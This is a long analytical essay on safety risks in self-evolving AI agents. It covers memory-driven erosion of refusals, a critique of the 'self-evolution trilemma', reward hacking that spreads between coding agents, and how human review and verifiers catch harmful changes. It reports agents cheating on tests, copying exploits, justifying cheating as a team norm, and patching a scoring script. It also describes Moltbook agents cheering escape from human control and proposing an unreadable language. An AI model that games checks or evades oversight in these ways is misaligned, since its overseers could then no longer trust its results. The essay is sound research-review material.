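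| Workflow for coding | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of these agents fully regained its original level of safety. In one model whose weights had changed, a short round of safety training raised the rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level. A warning had a much larger effect against infected software, raising Qwen3-235B's refusal rate from 7.3 to 69.0 percent. Controls can also block a dangerous action, but *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that they usually leave in place the memory or workflow that led to it.

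In a follow-up study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless web or household tasks, then tested them on harmful requests using three benchmarks. The harmful requests succeeded more often in all 21 comparisons. On one web benchmark, the success rate rose from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

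The content of the memories matters, not just the length they add to the prompt. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 38 percent, compared with 51 percent in the matching run with memories. A longer prompt may distract a model from its safety training, but that would not explain this difference. The memories are records of completed tasks, and they seem to make the agent more likely to act.

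Some of the apparent loss of safety in the household tests, however, was a gain in competence. Zhao and colleagues attributed 18 to 39 percent of the newly unsafe responses, depending on the model, to better formatting. The agents had previously formatted their output incorrectly, and the memories taught them to produce commands that worked. Adding memories of refusals kept the success rate down but also made the agents refuse harmless tasks more often.

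Cheng and colleagues found a more mixed pattern. Their agents received accurate feedback on whether each answer was right but none on trustworthiness, which the researchers tested separately. GPT-5.2's trustworthiness score fell from 0.758 to 0.581 on tool-use tasks with one memory method, and rose from 0.714 to 0.782 on science tasks with another. Most changes in mathematics were small declines. The paper describes an extreme case in which untrustworthy strategies eventually fill all of the memory, but the measured scores show no such trend across subjects.

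*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by giving agents a mixture of correct and misleading memories and, in some runs, biased feedback. Qwen3-235B gave harmful advice in 76.9 percent of question-answering cases in the first round, before it had saved any memories of its own. By the third round, the rate was still 76.9 percent without feedback, but 83.1 percent when simulated users praised risky answers. Most of the harm therefore came from the misleading memories the researchers had planted. A tool for correcting memories cut the first-round rate to 20.4 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for a safety prompt, but it helped much less on tasks that involved using other tools.

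### The self-evolution trilemma

The experiments so far show that safety can decay, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that under some conditions it must. Their "self-evolution trilemma" holds that no society of agents can keep evolving, stay completely isolated and remain as safe as it was at the start.

They begin with a standard of safety, the reference distribution $\pi^*$. For every possible text $z$, $\pi^*(z)$ is the probability with which an ideally safe system would produce it. Nearly all of this probability lies on a set $S$ of safe texts. Nobody can write $\pi^*$ down, but the proof only needs it to exist. If $P_t$ is the distribution of what the agents actually produce in round $t$, their distance from the standard is

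$$D(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z) \log \frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}$$

This is zero when the two match. It grows when the agents rarely produce texts that the standard makes common.

The isolation condition is that the next state of the system depends on the standard only through the present state:

$$\Pr(\text{next state, given the present state and the standard}) = \Pr(\text{next state, given the present state})$$

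The state in round $t$, written $\Theta_t$, consists of all the agents' weights. Whatever the agents learned about safety before the loop began is in $\Theta_0$, and they receive no correction afterwards.

In each round the agents produce $N$ texts, possibly after filtering them by a rule of their own, and then train on those texts alone. A rare kind of behaviour may be missing from the sample. If it has probability $p$, the chance that it does not appear at all is

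$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 texts, the chance that a sample contains no example of it is 37 percent for a sample of 1,000 texts and almost zero for a sample of 10,000. When the sample has no example, nothing in the training directly maintains the behaviour.

The argument then uses the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Under isolation,

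$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

An isolated system can't recover information it has lost about the standard by processing its own outputs, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't restore a word that the first copy lost.

The last step also assumes that if the sample contains nothing similar to a behaviour, training will on average reduce that behaviour's probability by some fixed fraction, apart from a small error. If a kind of safe behaviour that matters to the standard has become so rare that samples often miss it, it will then tend to become rarer still. The lost probability goes either to unsafe texts or to a narrower range of safe ones, and in both cases the distance $D$ grows.

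### Where the argument falls short

The inequality implies only that information about safety cannot increase, whereas Wang and colleagues write that it inevitably decays. An isolated loop that stores its original training data, or an unchanged copy of its first version, keeps all the information it had. The best reply, given in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026), is that limited samples and training errors usually cause some loss in practice. That is plausible for a model that trains only on its own output. Even then, the information could fall in every round without getting near zero, as the sequence 1, 0.75, 0.625, ... falls towards 0.5.

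The proof also has a technical problem, because it defines $\pi^*$ as one fixed distribution, and the mutual information between a fixed thing and anything else is always zero. The inequality is meaningful only if there are several possible standards and the mutual information measures how much the system's state reveals about which one is right.

How much information a system has about a standard also doesn't determine how closely the system follows it. If a safety rule is equally likely to be "always ask" or "never ask", a system that knows the rule and always does the opposite has complete information and never complies. If it forgets the rule and flips a coin instead, its information falls to zero, but its compliance rises to 50 percent.

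The final step of the proof avoids this problem because it works with distance directly, but it covers only a system that has already nearly lost some safe behaviour, and doesn't show that every isolated system gets to that point. Much of the conclusion also follows from the assumption that missing behaviours fade. In the simplest possible loop, the model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its last sample. With a sample of 1,000, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 texts vanishes about 37 percent of the time, keeps its frequency another 37 percent of the time and becomes more common the remaining 26 percent. Its average frequency stays the same. Over many rounds variety disappears by chance, as gene variants do in a small population. If 99 percent of the texts were safe at the start, the chance that the last surviving kind is safe is 99 percent. Random sampling makes such a loop less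 varied but doesn't push it towards danger. That requires a bias, such as a selection rule that rewards unsafe shortcuts.

The distance can even grow while the system stays just as safe. Suppose the standard for dangerous requests is to refuse outright half the time and to refuse with an offer of other help the other half. An agent that does each 45 percent of the time and complies the remaining 10 percent has a distance of 0.11. If it shifts to 85 percent outright refusals and 5 percent refusals with an offer of other help, the distance rises to 0.89, although it still complies 10 percent of the time.

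The proof's training step also leaves out some obvious precautions. A loop can mix its original data into every round, or refuse any update that fails a fixed set of safety tests. The data and the tests can both be part of the starting state, so neither breaks isolation. Wang and colleagues suggest regularly comparing the agents with the original model and restoring an earlier version when they drift too far. If that worked, an isolated system could keep its drift within bounds, and the three properties would be much less incompatible than the paper's title suggests.

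Most real loops are not isolated from the world. The support desk hears from customers every week, and a coding agent finds out whether its program runs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) attributes the trouble to the lack of an independent signal of correctness, not to the absence of people in itself. Human correction is one such signal, but tests and measurements can also provide one. In their survey, Wen and others conclude that purely closed loops degrade, that no practical system has to be purely closed, and that nobody knows how little outside input is enough.

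This objection holds only when the outside information is about the property in question. The Python interpreter checked whether the Absolute-Zero models' code worked, but it provided no information about whether to refuse a harmful request. So although the models received feedback from the world, they were still, for practical purposes, isolated from the safety standard. I think the trilemma paper's most valuable idea, once separated from its claim of impossibility, is that a loop containing no dangerous requests gives models no practice at refusing them.

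### Moltbook and twenty rounds of self-training

The paper's first set of evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wang and colleagues describe agents there developing an invented religion called Crustafarianism, applauding calls to escape human control, and proposing a compressed language that people can't easily read. Wang and colleagues treat Moltbook as a closed society whose members received no human feedback.

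Moltbook was not a closed system. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) finds that the dramatic posts about religion, consciousness and hostility to humans came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of direct human prompting. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people wrote the files that set the agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules. The posts used as examples were also selected, and there is no measure of how safe the same agents were beforehand. For these reasons, the posts are little use as a test of the theory that safety must decay in a closed system.

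The second, more relevant body of evidence comes from two self-improving systems that researchers ran on the small model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents talked to one another and saved summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, adding text designed to defeat refusals, and tested their truthfulness on 817 questions.

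Both systems got worse on both tests. With reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The memory system resisted the attacks better but lost truthfulness faster, perhaps because its summaries repeated earlier mistakes. (How faults pass between agents is a subject of its own.)

The harmfulness score was already 3.6 before most of the change, so the attack worked from early on. The experiment also had no comparison run in which the same system received an outside safety signal or kept some of its original data. It adds two more examples of decay to those Shao and colleagues found, but it can't show that isolation caused the decay, let alone that decay is unavoidable. The researchers did not test any of their proposed remedies.

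### When safety is part of the acceptance rule

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, built loops in which safety held. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that check permissions, such as whether a user may open a file or has agreed to a post being published. The edits were meant to reduce the resources needed to run the programs. Some loops accepted an edit only if the edited program passed a full set of tests, which covered both forbidden actions and permitted work, so a program could not pass by refusing everything. After 12 rounds, the programs from these loops were fully correct and needed on average over 43 percent fewer resources to run, not counting the tests.

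Nobody approved the individual edits. The rules and tests that people supplied at the start were enough while conditions stayed the same. One money-saving edit stored a user's permission until the user's access token changed. The researchers then changed the rules to let someone further up the chain withdraw permission without changing the token, so the edited program kept acting after permission was withdrawn.

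In 22 of 48 runs, the loop kept an unsafe program in use because it still relied on old test scores, although its archive contained a correct alternative every time. When the loop retested its archive under the new rules, the original tests found no unsafe programs still in use, but a separate set of tests found 3 out of 48. Safety therefore depended on the loop receiving a signal that the rules had changed, and on tests good enough to detect the programs that had become unsafe.

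The experiment also exposed a weakness in the usual acceptance rule, which keeps the current version if no proposal is better. When the current program was unsafe and every proposed repair failed, the loop correctly rejected the repairs but kept running the unsafe program. Zhang and colleagues recommend returning to an older version that passes the current tests, or pausing if there is none.

Stricter checks have a price. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 percent but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5 percent. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, examines what happens to this trade-off over a very long run. If harmful and harmless updates look similar to the check, it must become stricter as the number of rounds grows, or harmful updates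 will accumulate. Where the check's readings for the two kinds follow bell curves, the most good updates it can accept is

$$N \cdot \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of rounds, $B$ is the total number of harmful updates the owner will tolerate on average, and $\Delta$ is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a point.

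With $\Delta = 1$ and one tolerated harmful update, a million rounds yield at most about 87 good updates. A check that could prove updates safe would escape this limit, and Scrivens demonstrates one on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Shorter runs are much easier to protect. Over 100 rounds, the same formula allows about 9 good updates with $\Delta = 1$ and about 75 with $\Delta = 3$. A support desk that changes its prompt once a week would take almost two years to reach 100 rounds, so good safety tests could protect it for a long time if somebody keeps them up to date.

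## How one agent's shortcut spreads to the others

One agent's shortcut can spread to the others even when their prompts stay the same. Suppose a shop's support desk runs six responders, and one learns that it gets better ratings if it pays refunds without looking up the order. The others may pick up the habit by reading its conversations in a shared memory or receiving its best-rated replies as examples. A planning agent that learns the habit can pass it down as an instruction. If a router sends more customers to the highest-rated responder, the one with the shortcut will handle more of the work and supply more of the examples.

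Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the general concern that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into unwanted outcomes across a group. A shortcut that improves an agent's score is a likely candidate for this, because the loop favors copying behavior that scores well.

### Credit for a joint result

A loop has to identify its best agent before copying it, but successes are as hard to trace to one agent as errors are. Qi and colleagues point out that an error's origin becomes hard to see once the error has passed through several agents, and that attempts at improvement lack direction without a reliable diagnosis.

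Suppose a checker looks up each order and a responder writes the reply, and the customer gives one rating for the result. These averages are invented:

| Who works on the case | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Neither (a form letter) | 3.0 |
| Responder only | 3.4 |
| Checker only, with a form letter | 3.8 |
| Both | 4.4 |

A loop that credits whichever agent wrote the final message gives the responder credit for the whole gain of 1.4. The loop might then remove the checker to save money, and the rating would fall to 3.4.

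A better method is to ask what happens without each agent. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains teams of agents, calculates an agent's credit as

$$\text{credit}_m = R(\text{whole team}) - R(\text{team without agent } m)$$

This gives the checker 1.0 and the responder 0.6. These add up to 1.6, more than the real gain, because each agent makes the other more useful. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, fixes this by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join. The checker then gets 0.9 and the responder 0.5.

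Ten agents can form 1,024 possible teams, so researchers look for approximations instead of testing them all. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that this kind of credit exposes agents that contribute nothing, but calculating it the obvious way takes too much computation. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation and replays a run with one message left out. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), such replays can be exact when the written record contains everything that affects the outcome. A support desk can't do this because it can't reproduce how the customer would have responded.

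Even when credit is assigned perfectly, it measures only how much each agent contributed to the score. If a responder raises the average by 0.3 by paying bad claims, the formula correctly credits it with 0.3, and the loop selects the wrong agent for the others to copy.

### Source agents and clean targets

The most detailed study of how such habits spread comes from Meta. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first produced agents that cheat ("sources"), then had them work with unaltered models ("clean targets").

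The two sources were small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B. The researchers trained them on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described weaknesses in a common testing program and called exploiting them misaligned. They then gave the models ordinary instruction training, followed by 500 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,461 hard programming problems, with a reward for passing a test that had those weaknesses. Both models learned to exploit the weaknesses, although their prompts never mentioned cheating.

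A program counted as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of three known exploits and passed the weak test but failed a strict one that blocked all three. Both checks were needed because the exploit code might never run, and an honest program might fail the strict test for an unrelated reason. The researchers read 400 confirmed hacks and agreed with every label. The definition excludes other forms of cheating, such as stored answers, so the rates below probably understate the total.

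In the basic experiment, the target's prompt contained three, five or ten programs that the source had written for other problems, and a true statement that they had passed the automated grader. The target then wrote its own program. With ten examples from the Qwen source, 84.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's programs were confirmed hacks, compared with 17.4 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5. The corresponding figures for the Gemma source were 18.6, 12.1 and 0.0 percent. The Gemma source's exploit looked unrelated to the task, while the Qwen source's looked like a routine project file.

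Sources that had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning had almost no effect, with a highest rate of 2.1 percent.

### Feedback, plans, memory and routing

GPT-5.5's 0.4 percent rate covers only first attempts. When a target's first program failed, the researchers showed it the error messages and let it try again for up to eight rounds. GPT-5.5 then produced a confirmed hack on 24.9 percent of those problems.

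The table gives rates for the Qwen source in four situations.

| Target | Ten examples, first attempt | Ten examples, after a failed attempt | Source writes the plans | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 10.4% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% | 2.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% | 19.4% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | Not tested | 0.0% |
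| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 40.9% | 0.0% |

Small differences between the columns mean little because their denominators differ. The second column excludes problems on which the target passed the weak test right away, and the third counts a problem if any of up to 16 attempts contained a hack.

Llama almost never copied the exploit from examples but often carried it out when a plan called for it, while Opus 4.7 usually copied it on its first attempt but followed such plans much less often. A developer who tested only with examples or only with plans could easily pick the wrong model as the safe one. The Qwen source model had trained only as a coder, yet it recommended the exploit it used most in 68.1 percent of its plans. No target model's exploit rate exceeded 1 percent when a clean planner replaced Qwen.

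In the memory test, the source and target worked separately on the same problem in each of 12 rounds and saved their programs and test results to a memory that the target could read. The memory produced fewer hacks than the ten examples did, perhaps because it also contained the target's own work.

Hu and colleagues also tested routing by having an orchestrator, the agent that assigns tasks, choose between a source and three clean coders after seeing their earlier programs and pass records. Several orchestrators chose the source more often than they chose a clean version of the same model in an otherwise identical team. They still preferred the source without information about cost and size. The weak test had inflated the source's pass record, so the orchestrators could favor it without cheating themselves.

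In another arrangement, an agent combined four candidate programs into a final one. When the source's program was the only one that had passed, Gemini 3.1 Pro delivered a confirmed hack on 34.5 percent of problems and Opus 4.7 on 23.1 percent. When a clean coder's program had also passed, no model exceeded 1 percent. Honest work that passes seems to protect strongly against hacks, and it is also central to the theorem.

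### When a small share of hacked work grows

To test whether the habit survives without its source, Hu and colleagues built chains of six clean coders running on the same model. The first coder saw the source's programs, and each later coder saw only the previous coder's programs that had passed the weak test. On the full set of problems, the hacks were generally diluted by programs without hacks. On problems that the model solved at most half the time by itself, the hacks often persisted, and in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains from the Gemma source they became more common.

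The theorem explains the difference. Let $x_t$ be the share of hacks among the passing programs at step $t$. Each coder sees $k$ of these programs. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that it produces a hack after seeing exactly one, and $u_0$ its chance of passing after seeing none. For small shares,

$$x_{t+1} \approx \mathcal{R}\,x_t, \qquad \mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

If $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, a small share grows, and if it is below 1, the share dies out.

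In an invented case, coders make 1,000 attempts, each with five examples drawn from the shared programs, and 1 percent of those programs are hacks. About 50 attempts will include a hacked example. If 12 percent of the coders who see one copy it, they produce 6 hacks. If coders pass honestly 40 percent of the time, there are about 400 other passing programs, so the share of hacks rises from 1 to about 1.5 percent. This matches $\mathcal{R} = 5 \times 0.12 / 0.4 = 1.5$. On easier problems with an honest pass rate of 80 percent, there are still 6 hacks but about 800 other passing programs, so the share falls to about 0.7 percent and $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.75.

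The proof assumes that each attempt draws its examples at random from the previous coder's passing programs, that a coder's response depends only on how many of those examples are hacked, that no coder invents the hack unprompted, and that these response rates stay the same along the chain. Even then, a value below 1 guarantees decay only when the share of hacked programs starts small, because a large share could still grow.

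Response rates changed along Gemini's chains. Its coders increasingly added comments justifying the exploit, and these became more persuasive. On hard problems with five examples, Hu and colleagues estimated $\mathcal{R}$ at 3.40 for hacked programs with such comments (95 percent interval 1.44 to 6.34) and below 1 for those without. Programs from the sixth coder were also far more infectious than the original source's. With ten examples, they raised Qwen3-235B's rate from 15.6 to 87.1 percent. Deleting comments before sharing code would be an easy precaution to try, though the hacked programs with and without comments may also have differed in other ways.

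The researchers tested the dilution effect directly by adding known correct programs to the candidates for sharing. Their estimates implied that the hacks would stop spreading when these programs made up about 53 percent of the candidates. The hacks multiplied with no additions, persisted at 36 percent and declined at 53 and 69 percent. This confirms the estimate only roughly, because there were just three chains at each level.

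### Review by the coder or by a verifier

One remedy was self-review, which required the coder to check before each submission whether its program really solved the problem, and to rewrite it if not. This reduced hacking in every model tested, but most models still produced some confirmed hacks.

Separate verifiers did better. They blocked most hacks when used as a final check, although most became more lenient when told that the program had passed its tests. In another experiment, rejected programs went back to the planner and coder with the verifier's comments. All thirteen models tried as verifiers reduced the number of delivered hacks, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero.

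Even the verifiers that let through almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. Hu and colleagues chart the rejection rate for each verifier but state no overall percentage. The rate matters for more than wasted work, because a verifier changes the growth factor to

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{gate}} = \mathcal{R} \times \frac{a_H}{a_N}$$

where $a_H$ is the share of hacks it accepts and $a_N$ the share of other passing programs it accepts. With $\mathcal{R}$ at 3.40, a verifier that accepts 20 percent of hacks and 90 percent of the rest brings the factor down to 0.76, so a small share dies out. One that accepts 20 percent of both leaves it at 3.40, because it removes the honest programs that would have diluted the hacks. The researchers tested verifiers only with planners and coders, so this prediction for chains remains untested.

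### From a weak test environment to ordinary deployments

The sources were artificial because the researchers taught them about the weaknesses and then rewarded them for passing a test known to have them. The study therefore can't show how often a cheating agent would arise in an ordinary company. It gives stronger evidence about how cheating spreads once it starts. A Gemma model that was told to cheat, without the special training, spread its exploit about as well as the trained one. Exploits seem to spread when other agents can see hacked work with a passing grade, however that work came about.

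*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found the same kind of spread among released models that nobody had trained to cheat. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and their instructions forbade special-casing it. In teams told that passing the visible tests meant acceptance, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. When Vaid planted one accepted cheat in the team's record, cheating by GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 44 to 96 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

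Vaid's results also suggest that catching a cheat is not enough if other agents can still read it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. The timing of a warning mattered too. After an honest teammate warned them, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat was still unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 percent if it was already marked as accepted.

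A teammate's word alone has a smaller average effect. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave similar impossible tasks to 420 teams with a scripted teammate. The cheating rate was 62.9 percent when the teammate stayed silent, 66.2 percent when it admitted cheating and 55.7 percent when it said it had reported the problem. Most of the seven models cheated nearly always or never, which left little room for the teammate's message to change their behavior. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate, however, was 78.3 percent with a silent teammate, 98.3 percent after the admission and 45.0 percent when the teammate said it had reported the problem. Some agents justified their cheating as "the team norm".

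Both of these experiments made honest success impossible, which is the worst case for dilution. At a support desk, honest success is usually possible, because most customers will rate a good honest answer highly. But customers whose refund claims should be refused rarely give an honest reply a 5. If the desk saves only its top-rated refund conversations as examples, a large share of them could be refunds it should never have paid.

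## What is lost when no person reviews each change

An employee who read each refund conversation at the support desk before it became an example would probably have noticed that nobody had looked up the order. A closed loop has no employee to do this, and the resulting oversight gap has four parts that need different remedies.

Without human review, nobody authorises the change. The invented shop's managers might have agreed to spend an extra $2,400 a week on refunds, but it was their money and nobody asked them. More testing would not have revealed this problem, because the higher refund limit did raise the score.

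When no person reviews each change, no one checks the measure either. People who read a change often question the score that led to it. In Wahi's compliance loop, a wrong label led the optimiser to delete tax rules from an agent's prompt, and the pass rate rose. A lawyer who saw the deleted lines would have asked what was wrong with the test.

The running system also stops being the one that people approved. Suppose the shop's lawyers approve the responder in January and the tuner changes its prompt about once a week. By December, the prompt has changed almost fifty times since they approved it. The December prompt may be better, but the January approval is no evidence of that.

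Finally, it becomes unclear who is responsible. The tuner wrote the new refund limit and the acceptance rule kept it, but a developer wrote that rule and a manager chose the 4.5 target. This is harder to settle when there are several suppliers. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hospital with AI systems from four vendors. One system estimates how risky surgery is for each patient, and a ward alarm uses that estimate to decide how readily to alert staff. The vendor of the risk system recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The ward alarm may then work less well even though nobody changed it, and it isn't obvious which vendor is responsible.

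Careful review of each change can help a lot with all four problems, but most of them have remedies that take less work. A version log and a yearly re-approval keep the approval up to date, naming an owner settles who is responsible, and regular inspection of the test cases checks the measure. Authority is the hardest to replace, because someone has to decide, at least in general terms, what the loop may give up for a higher score.

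### Ninety-nine proposals or seven

The amount of review work depends on whether a person checks every proposal or only the accepted changes. In its eight-day run, AIDE² made 99 proposals, about one every two hours, day and night, and kept seven, about one every 27 hours.

If reading a rewrite takes an hour, a person who approves all 99 proposals before they are tested would spend 99 hours reading. The loop would wait much longer than that, because each proposal builds on earlier results. With one reviewer working eight hours a day, the loop would process about three proposals a day, and the run would take 33 working days. If the reviewer read only the rewrites that the acceptance rule would keep, reading would take seven hours. Even if each of those seven waited overnight, the run would take only about five days longer.

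A company could also let the loop finish and review only the final agent before anyone uses it. This single review is hard because the reviewer gets all seven rewrites at once. Srikanth and colleagues add that their agents' complexity could make them harder to fit into an existing product.

They also warn that a falsely accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for all later ones, so a single noisy comparison can derail the search. Reading the code would not reveal the error, since a rewrite that won by luck can look as sensible as a good one. But a reviewer could order a second test before accepting a rewrite. Retesting only the seven winners would add roughly 7 percent to the amount of testing.

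| Arrangement | What a person reads in the AIDE² run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every proposal | 99 rewrites | The loop waits, mostly for verdicts on changes that would fail anyway |
| Approve accepted changes | 7 rewrites | The reviewer already knows that the score went up |
| Read a random tenth of proposals | About 10 rewrites | A 48 percent chance of seeing none of the seven that mattered |
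| Audit at the end | One agent with seven rewrites in it | Whatever happened in between has already happened |
| Set limits in advance | No rewrites | The limits cover only what somebody foresaw |

I think approving accepted changes is the best of these options for a loop like AIDE², but any change that affects the scoring should go to a person even if the rest do not. The final agent in the AIDE² run included a patch to a task's private scoring script, with a note describing the repair as narrow and low-risk. The description was fair, but an agent that had rigged the script could have written the same note, so the reviewer would have to read the code rather than rely on the note.

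### When the system changes after every task

Reviewing the changes AIDE² accepts is practical because there are so few. But suppose the support desk saves a lesson to its memory after each of its 1,000 weekly conversations. At two minutes each, reading all the lessons would take about 33 hours a week, which is nearly a full-time job.

An employee could read a random 50 of the 1,000 lessons each week. If 100 lessons are bad, the sample will almost certainly include some. If ten are bad, the chance of including at least one is about 40 percent, and if only one is bad, the chance falls to 5 percent. Sampling can therefore show how common a fault is, but it is a poor way to stop any particular bad lesson, which matters when one shortcut can spread to other agents. The employee would do better to read every lesson that mentions refunds and sample the rest.

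Harmful changes cost more when audits are further apart. If the managers inspect the desk's settings every four weeks, a harmful change runs for about two weeks on average before they find it. At $2,400 a week, the higher refund limit would cost about $4,800. With an audit every 13 weeks, it would cost about $15,600. That may still be cheaper than weekly review, but the comparison works only for harm that the shop can afford and undo, so it can't justify two weeks of bad advice from a medical loop.

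Limits set in advance take no time once written, but their wording matters. Under a rule that lets the tuner raise the refund limit by at most 10 percent a week, a $50 limit could pass $100 in eight weeks. A fixed ceiling of $60 would prevent this.

### Salesforce's loop

Some companies combine these arrangements. Sechdeva's *Closing the Loop* describes a system at Salesforce that writes "skills", which are folders of instructions for AI agents. Human reviewers kept making the same comments on new skills, so the team built a weekly loop that turns repeated comments into changes to the system's own instructions.

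The loop starts only if contributors have merged at least 15 proposals for new skills and no earlier change from the loop is still waiting for review. A model groups the reviewers' comments and ranks the problems by frequency and severity. An editing agent then makes at most five improvements, covering at most 100 lines. Three kinds of test check whether the edited generator's skills activate on the right requests when more than 80 others could activate instead, whether they obey 21 formatting rules, and how an LLM judge rates them. Any regression stops the run. Otherwise, the loop submits a draft for a person to review.

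The condition about waiting changes is clever because the loop can never get more than one draft ahead of its reviewer. The burden was also small, since the loop made changes in only two of the first six cycles, and three stopped at the start for lack of new comments. Then the formatting conventions changed, and the loop made five corrections in the seventh cycle. It was responding to comments from reviewers, who had flagged the outdated guidance on five separate proposals, although Sechdeva writes that no one had noticed the drift.

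Salesforce wants to remove the human reviewer once its automated reviewer is reliable enough. Changes to evaluation datasets, bot settings and plug-in skills already go live without a person's approval if they pass automatic checks and a bot's review and have no open comments. Sechdeva describes these changes as having a low "blast radius", which is doubtful for the evaluation datasets. If those datasets include the cases that test the generator, a bad change could make every later score misleading.

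Removing the reviewer could also cut off the human comments the loop learns from. The loop measures success by how far repeated comments decline, but bored reviewers who approved everything would cause the same decline. Sechdeva warns against using the method where people already approve changes without reading them, but a team could gradually slip into that habit while the loop's main measure kept improving.

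### OpenAI's retraining guide

*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a guide by OpenAI and the consultancy Bain, involves a person at a different point. Its example agent summarises sections of a drug company's regulatory documents. Four graders score each summary. Three measure whether it keeps the exact chemical names, how close it is to 100 words and how similar it is to the source, and the fourth is an LLM judge. A summary passes if three of the four graders pass it or its average score is at least 0.85. If it fails, another agent rewrites the prompt and the summariser tries again.

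The loop runs on its own and alerts engineers only when it runs out of attempts. For real use, the guide recommends more safeguards and human approval of new prompts, and the published example run supports that advice.

On the first section, the original prompt averaged 0.805 and failed, while its second replacement averaged 0.762 and passed because it met more of the graders' separate thresholds. After five sections, the loop settled on version 5, which had run three times, more than any other version. The sample code selects the prompt with the highest total score, not the highest average, which favors prompts that run more often. Version 5 averaged 0.802, slightly below the original's single result, but the two figures come from different sections, so they don't show whether the prompt improved.

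Version 5 also contradicts the summariser's task, because it forbids paraphrasing, omitting or compressing anything and requires output with the same content and structure as the input. People were partly to blame, because the fixed instructions for the rewriting agent had called for summaries "without paraphrasing or omission". A careful reader would quickly spot the contradiction, but even extensive testing with those four graders could miss it.

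However, it seems that a person can look at a bad change and still not object to it. Kwatra and colleagues print this prompt and report that the method worked, though they later say that this version of the loop risks overfitting to its graders. GEPA, the published optimiser, gave them a much more sensible prompt, which asks for 45 to 70 words.

The guide rightly recommends keeping old versions so that engineers can go back to them. In the sample code, however, going back to version 3 deletes versions 4 and 5 from the history, and the next new prompt becomes version 4. This is only teaching code, and the fix is easy, but without it an auditor using that history would find no trace of the prompt that had caused the trouble.

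### How much a reviewer catches

The case for dropping per-change review is strongest when the reviewer adds little. People tend to accept a machine's recommendations, a habit called automation bias that researchers have long documented in fields such as aviation. Reviewing more changes can even catch fewer harmful ones if the reviewer gets tired. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two of AIDE²'s seven accepted rewrites were harmful. A reviewer who reads only those seven and catches 80 percent of problems would stop 1.6 of them on average. A tired reviewer who reads all 99 proposals and catches 20 percent would stop 0.4.

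Nobody can read a change to a model's weights, so a reviewer has only the test results to judge it by. A reviewer who approves whenever the results have improved makes the same decisions as the acceptance rule, but more slowly. To add anything, they need to run different tests or look at samples of the model's work.

The volume of work is growing too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 460* in June that the amount of code merged into the company's codebase in 2026 was eight times the 2021 to 2024 level. He calls this suggestive but not conclusive evidence of an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes the laboratory more productive. He gives no figure for how much of the code people read. If the number of reviewers had only doubled, each would have four times as much to check. Clark also estimates a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be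 able to design its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and few people might then be able to assess the changes.

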